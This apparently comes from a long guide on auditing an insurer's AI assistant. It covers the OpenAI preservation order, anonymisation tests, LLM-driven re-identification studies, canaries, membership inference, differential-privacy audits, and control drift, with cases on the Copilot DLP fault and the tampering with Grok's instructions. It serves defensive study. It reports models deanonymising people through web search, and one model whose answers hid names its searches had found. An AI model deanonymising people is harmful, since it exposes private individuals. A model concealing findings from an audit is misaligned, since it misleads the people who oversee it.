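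The test reveals almost nothing about long-term storage. A provider could turn off its cache and still keep every prompt for years, so a slow response on day 31 is no evidence that it has deleted the prompt. Another provider could share its cache widely but delete everything the next day.

### The preservation order against OpenAI

How long a company keeps data can change while its settings stay the same. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In January 2025, Ona T. Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its output logs. But she asked whether the company could separate the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them.

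On 13 May 2025, Wang found in *Order* (2025) that OpenAI had still not said whether it would separate and preserve these chats without a court order. She directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. A district judge left the order in place on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

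OpenAI said the order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without zero data retention. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API use covered by a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

A user who deleted a chat that summer would have seen it disappear from the account as usual. An auditor who compared the deletion settings before and after 13 May would have found nothing wrong. The auditor would have had to search the separate system or ask OpenAI about legal holds to learn that the chat still existed.

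The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), entered on 9 October, ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving data from accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever the requests came from.

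Courts can also order a company to give its opponents data it still holds. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs after removing identifying details. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

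The two sides still disagree about what OpenAI deleted. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them. According to MediaPost, they claim that some of the destroyed logs came from users who had deleted their chats or turned off chat saving. Those users had asked for the deletion that the plaintiffs object to. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies violating a preservation order. OpenAI's chronology of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, has entries up to October 2026 but lists no ruling on the request.

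If the insurer's assistant had used OpenAI's API without zero data retention in mid-2025, the insurer's promise would have become false even though neither the insurer nor the software firm had changed anything. The insurer should therefore state the exception for legal holds in its promise and require each supplier to report a hold where the law allows. The auditor should ask every supplier in writing whether a hold applies.

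### Keeping logs while deleting data

Auditors also have reasons to want data kept. If the insurer discovers in June that the assistant leaked a diagnosis in March, someone has to find out who saw it, but the prompts would already be gone. Anthropic found its January security incident in August only because it still had the transcripts, which would have been deleted under a 30-day limit.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, however, requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary, as ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, explains. Keeping a log because it might someday be useful is hard to justify under that rule, especially if the log contains medical details. Logs are also an attractive target for attackers, since they hold text from many claims in one place.

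The insurer can reduce the conflict by separating the record of an event from its content. It could delete the text after 30 days but keep, for a year, the handler's account number, the time, the identifiers of the files the assistant retrieved and the result of each permission check. If a leak was discovered in June, the auditor could still see that a motor handler's question had retrieved an injury file in March, but the exact wording would be gone. The remaining record would also need a deletion date, because it identifies the handler and may point to a customer, which makes it personal data.

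Software can preserve some evidence of a prompt's wording by calculating a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If a handler later produces a copy of the prompt, the auditor can check whether it matches the code. Someone could also use the codes to test guesses about a prompt's wording, so the software should calculate them with a secret key, and the insurer should restrict access to that key.

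If the insurer has a specific reason to keep the full text of some prompts, such as a suspected leak, it can move only those prompts into a restricted store. Each exception needs a written reason, a person responsible and an end date. Encrypting the store and limiting who can read it reduce the harm if something goes wrong, but they don't shorten how long the prompts are kept, and the insurer can't count those prompts as deleted.

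Some analysis can happen before deletion. Each night, software could count how often the assistant denied access or retrieved files outside a handler's clearance, then store the totals without the prompts. The totals would show a sudden rise in these failures, but they would miss any problem that nobody had thought to count.

The deletion log should contain a random identifier for each prompt, the store it was deleted from and the time of deletion, but no text from the prompt. Otherwise the log the insurer keeps to prove deletion would contain another copy of that text.

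## Checking whether data is anonymous

The insurer also promises to remove identities from the logs before its analysts see them. A search for leftover names tests only part of this promise, because a reader can often recognise a person without seeing their name. Whether an entry identifies someone also depends on what the reader already knows.

### One note in three versions

Suppose a claims handler pastes this note into the assistant, which stores it in the log: "Helen Marsh, policy 48213, broke her wrist on 12 May when a van hit her bicycle. She is the organist at Harrowmere church and cannot play until August."

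| Version | What the analyst reads | Who could still identify Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted | "[Name], policy [number], broke her wrist on 12 May when a van hit her bicycle. She is the organist at [place] church and cannot play until August." | Anyone who knows of an injured organist, or who can look up the accident in the claims database |
| Pseudonymised | "Customer K7Q2 broke her wrist on 12 May when a van hit her bicycle. She is the organist at [place] church and cannot play until August." | The same people, and anyone who has the list that matches codes to customers |
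| Anonymised | "The insurer received 214 claims for cycling injuries between April and June." | Nobody, unless other figures isolate her claim |

*Redaction* removes or covers chosen details, and data can be called redacted even if the editing worked poorly. *Pseudonymisation* replaces direct identifiers, such as names and policy numbers, with codes that someone with further information can reverse. It lets analysts follow one customer across log entries, but each entry adds to what they know about that customer. *Anonymisation* has to rule out identification by any means reasonably likely to be used.

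Totals can reveal information about one person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A company publishes that its engineers earn a total of €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that a team of five of them earns €480,000 in total. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

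### The European tests

In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, published three tests for anonymous data. The tests are whether someone can single out one person's record, link records about the same person, or infer facts about a person from the data.

The redacted note fails all three. If no other entry mentions an organist, a reader can single out Marsh's. If a parish newsletter reports that its organist, Helen Marsh, is away until August after a cycling accident, the reader can link the note to her. The reader can then infer that she broke her wrist and made an insurance claim, neither of which was in the newsletter.

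The EDPB's 2026 guidelines refine these tests into three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of details that relates to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record "with certainty or high likelihood" to the same person's record in another dataset, in the wording given by the law firm William Fry in *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific to a person and meaningful. A meaningful conclusion could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on their data, not on general knowledge.

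For example, the analysts might learn from the logs that cyclists often break their wrists, and conclude that a new customer who cycles might break one. That conclusion is about one person but doesn't depend on that person's data, so it doesn't make the logs fail the inference test.

Data that meets all three criteria counts as anonymous. If it fails any of them, the organisation has to examine whether the failure could allow someone to be identified. For instance, a set of answers to an opinion survey may be unique but contain nothing that could be linked to the person who gave them.

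The EDPB requires the likelihood of identification to be "insignificant", not zero. Under its guidelines, this depends on factors such as cost, time, available information and foreseeable technology. An auditor can measure how often an attack succeeds, but the insurer still has to justify calling that rate insignificant.

Some common arguments that data is anonymous are weak under the EDPB's guidelines. The EDPB cautions against arguing that nobody has a motive to identify people, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. A contract that forbids identification isn't the same as a legal prohibition and should only supplement technical measures. If a recipient lacks the skill to identify people but could easily hire someone who has it, the method still counts as reasonably likely to be used. A dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for every person in it.

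The guidelines are still a draft. The consultation runs until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), and the final version is meant to replace the 2014 opinion.

### Anonymous to whom

The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in *EDPS v SRB*, a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees privacy in EU institutions, and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks. The SRB had collected comments from shareholders and creditors affected by its action on the bank Banco Popular Español. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to them. The SRB then passed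 the comments to a third party.

In September 2025 the court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. The coded comments were personal data for a recipient only if that recipient could reasonably identify the writers. But the SRB's duty to tell the writers who would receive their data depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). It could, so it had to tell them about the recipient even if the recipient could not identify them. The judgment, *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), set aside a lower court's decision and sent the case back.

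Lawmakers still disagree about how far the ruling goes. The European Commission put its own interpretation into a proposal to amend EU digital law. Stalla-Bourdillon (2026) reports in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* that the Council of the European Union rejected this approach in February 2026, after a negative opinion from the EDPB and the Supervisor.

If the insurer sent pseudonymised logs to an independent research institute that had no way to identify customers, the logs might be anonymous for the institute. They would remain personal data for the insurer, and also for a software firm that analysed them on the insurer's behalf, because the EDPB applies the insurer's perspective to both companies.

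The insurer's own analysts differ from the institute because their employer has a database that lists every accident by date. The van, the bicycle and 12 May are probably enough to find Marsh in it. The insurer should therefore promise only pseudonymised logs unless it can also remove such details. The EDPB says organisations should not describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people in it are still identifiable.

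### Why an accurate name detector is not enough

The de-identification software looks for names in the insurer's logs and replaces those it finds. Its *recall* is the share of real names it finds. Suppose the logs contain 100,000 notes with five names each, and the software has a recall of 99%. It finds 495,000 of the 500,000 names and misses 5,000. If its errors are independent, about 4.9% of the notes (1 − 0.99⁵) still contain at least one name.

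The 99% is an estimate. Suppose the auditor marks 2,000 names by hand in a random sample and finds that the detector missed 20. The 95% confidence interval for the share it misses runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%, so the detector may have left about 3,000 to 7,700 names in the full log. The auditor has to read the original notes to find missed names, because checking only the words the detector flagged would reveal only false alarms.

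The errors may also mainly affect certain people. A detector can miss misspelled names, names that are also ordinary words (such as Grant or Rose), and names from languages that were rare in its training data. If 10,000 of the 500,000 names belong to one such group and the detector finds only 80% of them, that group accounts for 2,000 of the 5,000 missed names. The auditor should report recall separately for groups like these.

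Even perfect recall wouldn't protect Marsh. Her redacted note contains no name, and the name detector isn't meant to catch a word like "organist". The auditor has to try to identify her to find out whether other people could.

### A re-identification test

A *re-identification test* is an authorised attempt to work out who the people in supposedly anonymous data are. Before it begins, the auditor and the insurer agree on five things:

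1. **Sample.** The auditor draws notes at random to estimate how many people are identifiable, and adds a separate set of unusual notes to look for the worst cases.
2. **Outside information.** A tester who plays an analyst may use the claims database. One who plays an outsider may use only public sources.
3. **Confidence threshold.** The tester names a person only above a stated level of confidence and otherwise abstains.
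4. **Verified matches.** Someone who did not take part in the search compares each answer with the original, unedited note.
5. **False matches.** The auditor counts wrong names separately from abstentions, because a wrong name could attach an injury or a fraud investigation to an unrelated person.

The test creates its own privacy risk, because testers who put details of real notes into a web search or an outside language model share those details with the service's operator. The insurer can avoid much of this risk by running the model and a copy of the allowed sources on its own computers.

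Suppose the tester examines 400 random notes, names a person for 30 of them, and gets 24 right. *Precision*, the share of names that are correct, is 24 in 30, or 80%. *Recall*, here the share of all examined notes that the tester correctly identified, is 24 in 400, or 6%. This suggests that about 6,000 notes in the whole log are identifiable, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3,900 to 8,800.

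A stricter threshold might leave only 12 names, all correct. Recall would fall to 3%, but an attacker could rely on nearly every answer. The auditor should report results at several thresholds, because a blackmailer needs to be sure about one person while a marketing company may accept many errors.

Under the EDPB's guidelines, an attack can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. But in one of the EDPB's examples, an attacker makes many guesses about employees' salaries and gets one employee's right, without knowing which guess is correct. The EDPB doesn't count this as effective, because the attacker can't distinguish that employee from the others with enough confidence.

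### What language models can identify

Searching for people by hand takes hours, which used to protect most of them from being identified. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models remove this protection. They collected the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who each person was. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each person to a language model that could search the web.

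The model correctly identified 226 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 and abstained on nearly all the rest, which gives a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

In a larger experiment, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, the language models found 45.1% of the matches. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on film ratings that Netflix had published, found 0.1%.

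More text made people easier to identify. The researchers also split the posts of individual Reddit users into two profiles and tried to match them by the films each profile discussed. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. The insurer's customer codes could have a similar effect, because ten notes with the code K7Q2 might identify the customer even if one might not. An auditor should test all the entries for a customer together as well as single notes. The insurer could also use a new code for each claim if the analysts don't need to follow customers across claims.

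Lermen and colleagues warn that their recall figures may be too high for people who try to hide their identity, since someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page is probably not very careful about anonymity. They expect the rate of false matches to carry over better to other settings. Some of the posts may also have been in the models' training data, but performance improved with more reasoning effort, which suggests that memorization does not fully explain the results.

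### The published Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with some details redacted. Scientists gave 125 of them. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 scientists' interviews that mentioned published work, then used a language model with web search to look for the publications. The model reported very high confidence in seven cases. Li checked all seven by hand and accepted six. Some of the publications were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee, while papers with several authors only narrowed the possibilities. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

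Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li replies that participants may still have expected anonymity, partly because the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

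Lermen and colleagues tested their model on 33 of the scientists' interviews. It named 11 people. The transcripts contradicted two of the names, so the researchers judged only the other nine correct. The model refused or abstained on the remaining 22 interviews.

Neither study could confirm its matches with the participants. Li and Jianing Wen then studied all 1,250 interviews (*AgentDoxx*, 2026). They repeated the search up to four times for each promising interview, and generally accepted a match only if the same person came up at least three times. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Repeating the search filters out random errors, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

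To measure accuracy, Wen and Li created 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people whose identities they knew. The five best configurations of models identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. For six configurations, precision was 18% to 45% across all answers, but 89% to 97% across the answers that the model gave with high confidence. An attacker could therefore discard most wrong answers without checking them.

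Three models that anyone can download identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web, using what they had learned in training. An auditor who blocks internet access therefore does not remove all the outside information a model can use to identify people.

Wen and Li also tested defences on 143 of the synthetic interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. Software that masked names, places and similar details reduced average accuracy from 75.1% to 62.0%, but at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Replacing identifying facts with false ones reduced average accuracy to 34.2%, though some models discounted the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. False facts would also make the insurer's logs less useful, because the analysts need to know what went wrong in real claims.

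These rates don't predict how many of the insurer's customers an outsider could identify. Wen and Li chose people who had talked about themselves publicly, and even among them, the configurations on average confidently identified 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Most of the insurer's customers probably have less written about them online than a professor, but the analysts have the claims database, which is far more useful for identifying customers than the web.

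### What a model has memorised

If the software firm trains a new version of the assistant on old claims notes, the model itself may contain personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) concludes that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous must be decided case by case. According to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the developer must show with evidence that people are very unlikely to extract personal data from the model or obtain it through ordinary questions.

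*Memorisation* means that a model has stored details of particular training texts and can reproduce them. It can be hard to distinguish from a good guess. If the assistant completes "Helen Marsh broke her" with "wrist", it may have memorised her note, or it may have learned that cyclists often break their wrists. To distinguish the two, the EDPB suggests that a developer produce one version of the model from all the data and another without the person's records. If only the first version supports the conclusion that Marsh broke her wrist, that conclusion depends on her data.

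Retraining a large model for every customer would cost far too much, so auditors use *canaries*, which are marker records they add to the training data before training. For example, a canary might be a note that mentions a green canoe and ends with a random six-digit reference number. There are a million possible numbers, so if the trained model completes the note correctly on the first attempt, it has almost certainly memorised the note.

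A model may have partly memorised a canary without ever writing it out. With access to the model's probabilities, the auditor can rank all million numbers by how likely the model considers each one. The canary's *exposure* is then:

exposure = log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(rank)

If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is about 20 bits. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10 bits, and it had only a one in 1,000 chance of ranking that high without memorisation. A rank near the middle gives about 1 bit and is no evidence of memorisation.

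Models memorise repeated text more readily, so the auditor should plant some canaries once and others 10 or 100 times. A canary that appears once is the closest match to an ordinary claims note, but it may be easier or harder to memorise because its random numbers don't resemble the rest of the text. Canaries have to be planted before training, so an auditor who arrives later can't use them.

### Membership inference

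A *membership inference* attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. If the software firm trained a model only on fraud investigations, just learning that Marsh's note was included would reveal that the insurer had investigated her. William Fry notes that Opinion 28/2024 includes membership inference among the attacks developers have to consider.

The attack often relies on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it has seen before. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to a note and guesses that the note was in the training data if the probability is above a threshold. Common phrases also get high probabilities, so a better test compares the result with the probability from a similar model trained without the note.

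The choice of notes can invalidate the test. If the members are all from 2024 and the non-members from 2026, the tester may be detecting new policy wording instead of membership. To avoid this, the software firm can keep a random half of a group of notes out of training, and the auditor can try to tell the two halves apart.

As with an automated grader, the auditor reports a true positive rate (for members) and a false positive rate (for non-members), because overall accuracy can be misleading. If there are equally many members and non-members, a test that recognises 10% of members with a 1% false positive rate is right only 54.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. But its "member" answers are right ten times out of 11, so an attacker who acts only on those could do real harm to the people identified.

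### Differential privacy and its audit

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much including or leaving out one person's record can affect a result, such as a published total or a trained model. During training, software typically limits how much each record can change the model in a single step, then adds random noise.

Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ by one record, and let *M* be the training method. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results:

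Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much adding or removing one record can raise the probability of a result, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, often less than one in a million. The table covers the case where δ is zero and an attacker initially gives a record a 50% chance of being in the training data.

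| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | Highest confidence the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2.3 | 10 | 91% |
| 5 | 148 | over 99% |

An auditor can use membership inference to check a claimed ε. Let *S* be all the trained models for which the auditor's test answers "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of this answer is the true positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). The definition therefore requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which gives:

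ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

With a true positive rate of 10%, a false positive rate of 1% and δ equal to zero, ε must be at least ln(0.10/0.01) = ln(10), or about 2.3. An ε of 1 would limit the true positive rate to about 2.7% at that false positive rate, so if the software firm had claimed an ε of 1, its claim would be false. The cause might be a programming error, such as a failure to add noise.

The figure of 2.3 does not account for sampling error. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 small models with the record and 1,000 without it, and the test result is "member" for 100 of the first group and 10 of the second. The true positive rate could be as low as 8.2% and the false positive rate as high as 1.8%, so the auditor can claim with 95% confidence only that ε is at least about 1.5. For a large model, even ten training runs may take too much compute. Auditors can instead plant many canaries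 in a single run, but they then need a different calculation because all the results come from one model.

The measured minimum can disprove a claimed ε but can't confirm one. If the firm had claimed an ε of 8, a minimum of 2.3 would be consistent with the claim, but the true ε could still be higher than 8. An ε of 8 also guarantees little privacy, since it would permit an attack that recognises more than 99.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

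The auditor should also ask what counts as one record. If the firm protects each note with an ε of 1 and Marsh has five notes, the guarantee for her weakens to an ε of 5. The guarantee covers only what the model learned in training. If retrieval copies her note into the model's input, the model can repeat it word for word.

### Why a failed attack does not prove anonymity

A model that names nobody in a re-identification test may have declined to try. In one of Wen and Li's experiments, an instruction not to identify people cut the models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview identified nobody correctly under this instruction, yet its search results contained the right name for 62% of the interviews. An auditor who read only its answers would have concluded that the interviews were much more anonymous than they were. Auditors should read the search results too, and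 record refusals separately from searches that found nothing.

A random sample could also easily miss a rare identifiable note, such as one about the only organist. If the tester examines 300 random notes and identifies no one, up to about 1% of the log could still be identifiable, by the same calculation as for 300 failed attacks. In a log of 100,000 notes, that is up to about 1,000 notes.

Another attacker may also know more than the tester did. Marsh's neighbours know about the accident, and a former colleague may recognise the way she describes it. The EDPB lists friends, neighbours, rogue employees, journalists and criminals among those whose knowledge may matter, depending on who could obtain the data.

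New information can also make an unchanged transcript identifiable later. In the seventh interview that Li checked, the scientist described a project that was probably still under review at a journal. Li found earlier papers by a largely overlapping group of authors but didn't count the case as a success. Once the journal publishes the paper, anyone repeating the search may be able to identify the scientist.

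## What control drift is and why it happens

An anonymised transcript can become identifiable without anyone editing it. Safeguards on access and deletion can also weaken after an auditor has confirmed that they work.

*Control drift* is a growing gap between what testers verified a control did and what it does now, whether or not anyone changed a setting. The gap can open overnight or widen over months. To show drift, an auditor needs a testable statement of the control, a dated result and a later result from a comparable test. If the insurer's assistant disclosed a marker in none of the 520 "deny" checks in January but in 12 of them in July, the access control has drifted. Without the January result, the auditor would know only that the control is broken.

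### Changed settings, old faults and changed data

*Configuration drift* occurs when a system's actual settings depart from the approved baseline. *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey et al., 2011; NIST Special Publication 800-128) defines a baseline as a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on, and may change only through an approval procedure.

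Configuration drift can be harmless. If an administrator sets the assistant to log handlers out after 15 idle minutes instead of the approved 30, the setting has drifted but no control is weaker. A control can also drift even if no setting changes, for example when an expired password stops the deletion program for six weeks.

A fault present since launch isn't drift. If the deletion program never touched the software firm's debugging copies, the control never did what the insurer promised, and an audit that passed it was incomplete. The auditor can distinguish drift from an original fault by restoring an archived version of the system and repeating the failed test on it. If the old version fails too, the fault was probably there from the start. Johnson and colleagues recommend keeping old baselines, partly to help investigate incidents. But this comparison may be impossible if the model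 provider has withdrawn the old model.

*Data drift* occurs when the data a model receives differs from the data used to train or test it. After a hailstorm, handlers might ask mostly about dented roofs. The assistant's answers may get worse, but its permission checks work as before.

Data drift can cause control drift if a control relies on a model. The insurer's name detector found 99% of all names but only 80% of those in a group that made up 2% of the total. If the insurer expands abroad and that group grows to 20%, the detector's overall recall falls to about 95.5%, even though it performs as well as before on each group. In a log with 500,000 names, it would miss about 22,000 instead of 5,000.

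### Four test cases

| What happened | Example at the insurer | Configuration drift? | Control drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setting changed | An engineer extends the expiry of prompts from 30 to 90 days to trace a fault, and forgets to change it back | Yes | Yes |
| The setting stayed, but enforcement failed | The expiry is still 30 days, but after an update the deletion program skips one store | No | Yes |
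| Settings and enforcement stayed, but documents, users or tools changed | Staff start saving copies of injury files in a folder that every handler can open | No | Yes |
| Everything stayed, but a new attack appeared | Someone publishes a wording that gets past a filter | No | Disputed |

Control drift can happen even when a change is approved. If the insurer had formally approved the 90-day expiry and updated its baseline, there would be no configuration drift, but it would still be breaking its promise to delete prompts after 30 days.

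The shared folder counts as drift even though the document store enforces the folder's permissions correctly, because the insurer promised that handlers would not see content outside their clearance, and they now can.

The new attack is harder to classify. One view is that it exposed a fault present since launch, and the filter is no weaker than it was, because the attack would have worked on the day of the audit if anyone had known about it. The opposing view is that protection has become worse for the insurer's customers, because they care whether an attacker can get their files today.

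The first view fits the definition better, because the filter would still pass the tests it passed in January. The distinction also affects the repair, since restoring an earlier version can undo drift but can't remove a weakness that version already had.

If a control's wording refers to what attackers can do, the control can drift when attackers become more capable. The standard for anonymous logs is worded this way. Language models made it easier to identify people by searching the web for clues, so logs that had met the standard could stop meeting it without changing.

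Old tests alone aren't enough. Majumdar and colleagues note that AI systems face evolving threats and changing user behaviour, and that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem.

### The Copilot fault CW1226324

Organisations can label emails "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to keep them out of Microsoft 365 Copilot's answers. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders even though the policy was still switched on. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, Underhill (2026) places the fault in the chat's "Work" tab.

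Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft issued an alert, numbered CW1226324, on 3 February. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft blamed an unspecified "code issue" and began to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the fault. The Stack suggests that the fault attracted little attention for two weeks because the alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages". On 19 February Microsoft was still monitoring the fix as it reached the remaining customers. The fix therefore began nearly two weeks after the first reports, and some customers may have had the fault for about four weeks.

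Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It explained that Copilot could return content from emails that users had written and kept in their own folders. It also said that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", although Copilot should have excluded the protected emails.

The statement is about who can read an email, but the policy controls whether an AI system can process it. A company may want a lawyer to be able to open her own confidential email but still keep it out of an AI system. That control failed even if nobody saw someone else's email. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether data had left any organisation or crossed boundaries within one.

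An administrator who reviewed the settings would have found the policy active and the labels correct, but a simple test would have revealed the fault. Office365ITPros ran such a test after the fix had arrived. It sent an email labelled confidential about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose it. Any customer could have run the same test in January. Microsoft could have too, since sent confidential emails normally end up in Sent Items.

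The case may not be control drift. TechInformed reports that the public copies of Microsoft's incident notices omit when the defect arose and how many customers and emails it affected. If an update in January broke a policy that had worked, this was drift, because enforcement changed while the setting stayed the same. If Copilot had never applied the policy to those two folders, the fault had existed since launch. A customer with a dated December test of Sent Items would know which explanation was right.

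### How reasonable changes weaken controls

Johnson and colleagues describe a procedure that should catch harmful changes. Someone requests and records a change, others analyse and test its effect on security, and a person independent of the requester approves it. Staff then make the change and verify that it worked. NIST also expects monitoring, because careful planning and approval usually aren't enough to keep a system secure. NIST (2019) made no significant changes to this guidance when it updated the guide, so the advice predates today's AI assistants. It still applies to them, since the guide's "configuration items" can include documents and custom code as well as machines.

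Emergency exceptions often outlast the emergency. When a system is failing, everyone wants the administrator to open access quickly. Closing it afterwards helps nobody's work that day and might break something. Johnson and colleagues accept that some changes can't wait for approval, but want the approving group to review them as soon as practical. An exception with no end date or owner is easy to miss in that review.

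**Permissions accumulate** for a similar reason. Handlers complain when they lack a permission but rarely when they have too many. Suppose 300 handlers change teams each year and administrators fail to revoke their old permissions in 10% of cases. After three years, up to 90 people can open files they no longer need, and the assistant will search those files for them.

**New connectors** give the assistant data or tools that the audit didn't cover. For example, the insurer may connect it to a calendar so it can book garage visits. If appointment notes mention injuries, the assistant can now get medical details from a calendar that its owner may never have classified as sensitive.

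**Edited standing instructions** can change behavior that the edited line doesn't mention. If the software firm tells the model to "always give a complete answer", the model may give less weight to another instruction about withholding details. A programmer who always has permission changes reviewed may skip review for an edit like this because a sentence of English seems harmless.

**Changed defaults** affect customers who never chose a value. If the insurer relied on a supplier's standard storage period, its baseline may not mention that period, in which case comparing settings against the baseline would not reveal that the supplier had lengthened it.

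Provider updates do not go through the insurer's approval procedure. The provider may test an update thoroughly for its customers in general without knowing that one of them relies on the model to recognise medical terms.

**Staff turnover** removes knowledge that nobody wrote down. For example, an administrator who updated permissions every Friday may leave, and her replacement may assume the software does it. People may also not know about the approval procedure, or believe it doesn't apply to them. Johnson and colleagues list both as causes of unauthorised changes, along with accidents, attacks and delays in updating the records.

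**Split ownership** means no company sees the whole system. The insurer knows who should read which file, the software firm knows how retrieval works, and the provider knows when the model changed. Each company can approve a change that is safe in its own part of the system. Johnson and colleagues warn that a change to one component may affect others, but the people who approve it can consider only the effects they know about.

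Organisations can also become used to warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the seals of the booster rockets after earlier flights, but the shuttles had returned safely, and people gradually began to treat the damage as acceptable. In the same way, an insurer that finds an old exception still open after a year without a leak may take this as evidence that the exception is safe, when it may only mean that nobody has attacked it.

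Even small risks add up. If each change has an independent 2% chance of breaking a control, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 50 changes will break it.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. In 2025 xAI published accounts of two changes to Grok's standing instructions that had gone wrong.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's instructions to make it give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement, which called the change unauthorised. Grok began discussing claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, so any user could have noticed. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and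 the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours, but that xAI took more than a day to explain them.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted someone had circumvented its review process for changes to Grok's instructions. The company promised measures to stop employees from editing the instructions without review, which suggests that at least one employee had been able to do so. The instructions had drifted from their approved text, but the weak control over who could edit them probably predated this change. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Johnson and colleagues explain that without limits on who has the technical access to make a change, nothing stops people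 from bypassing the review.

xAI then began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also planned to monitor Grok constantly, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Publication made intended changes visible. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI openly told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes another new instruction, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. These edits weren't configuration drift if xAI had approved them, because they changed the baseline itself.

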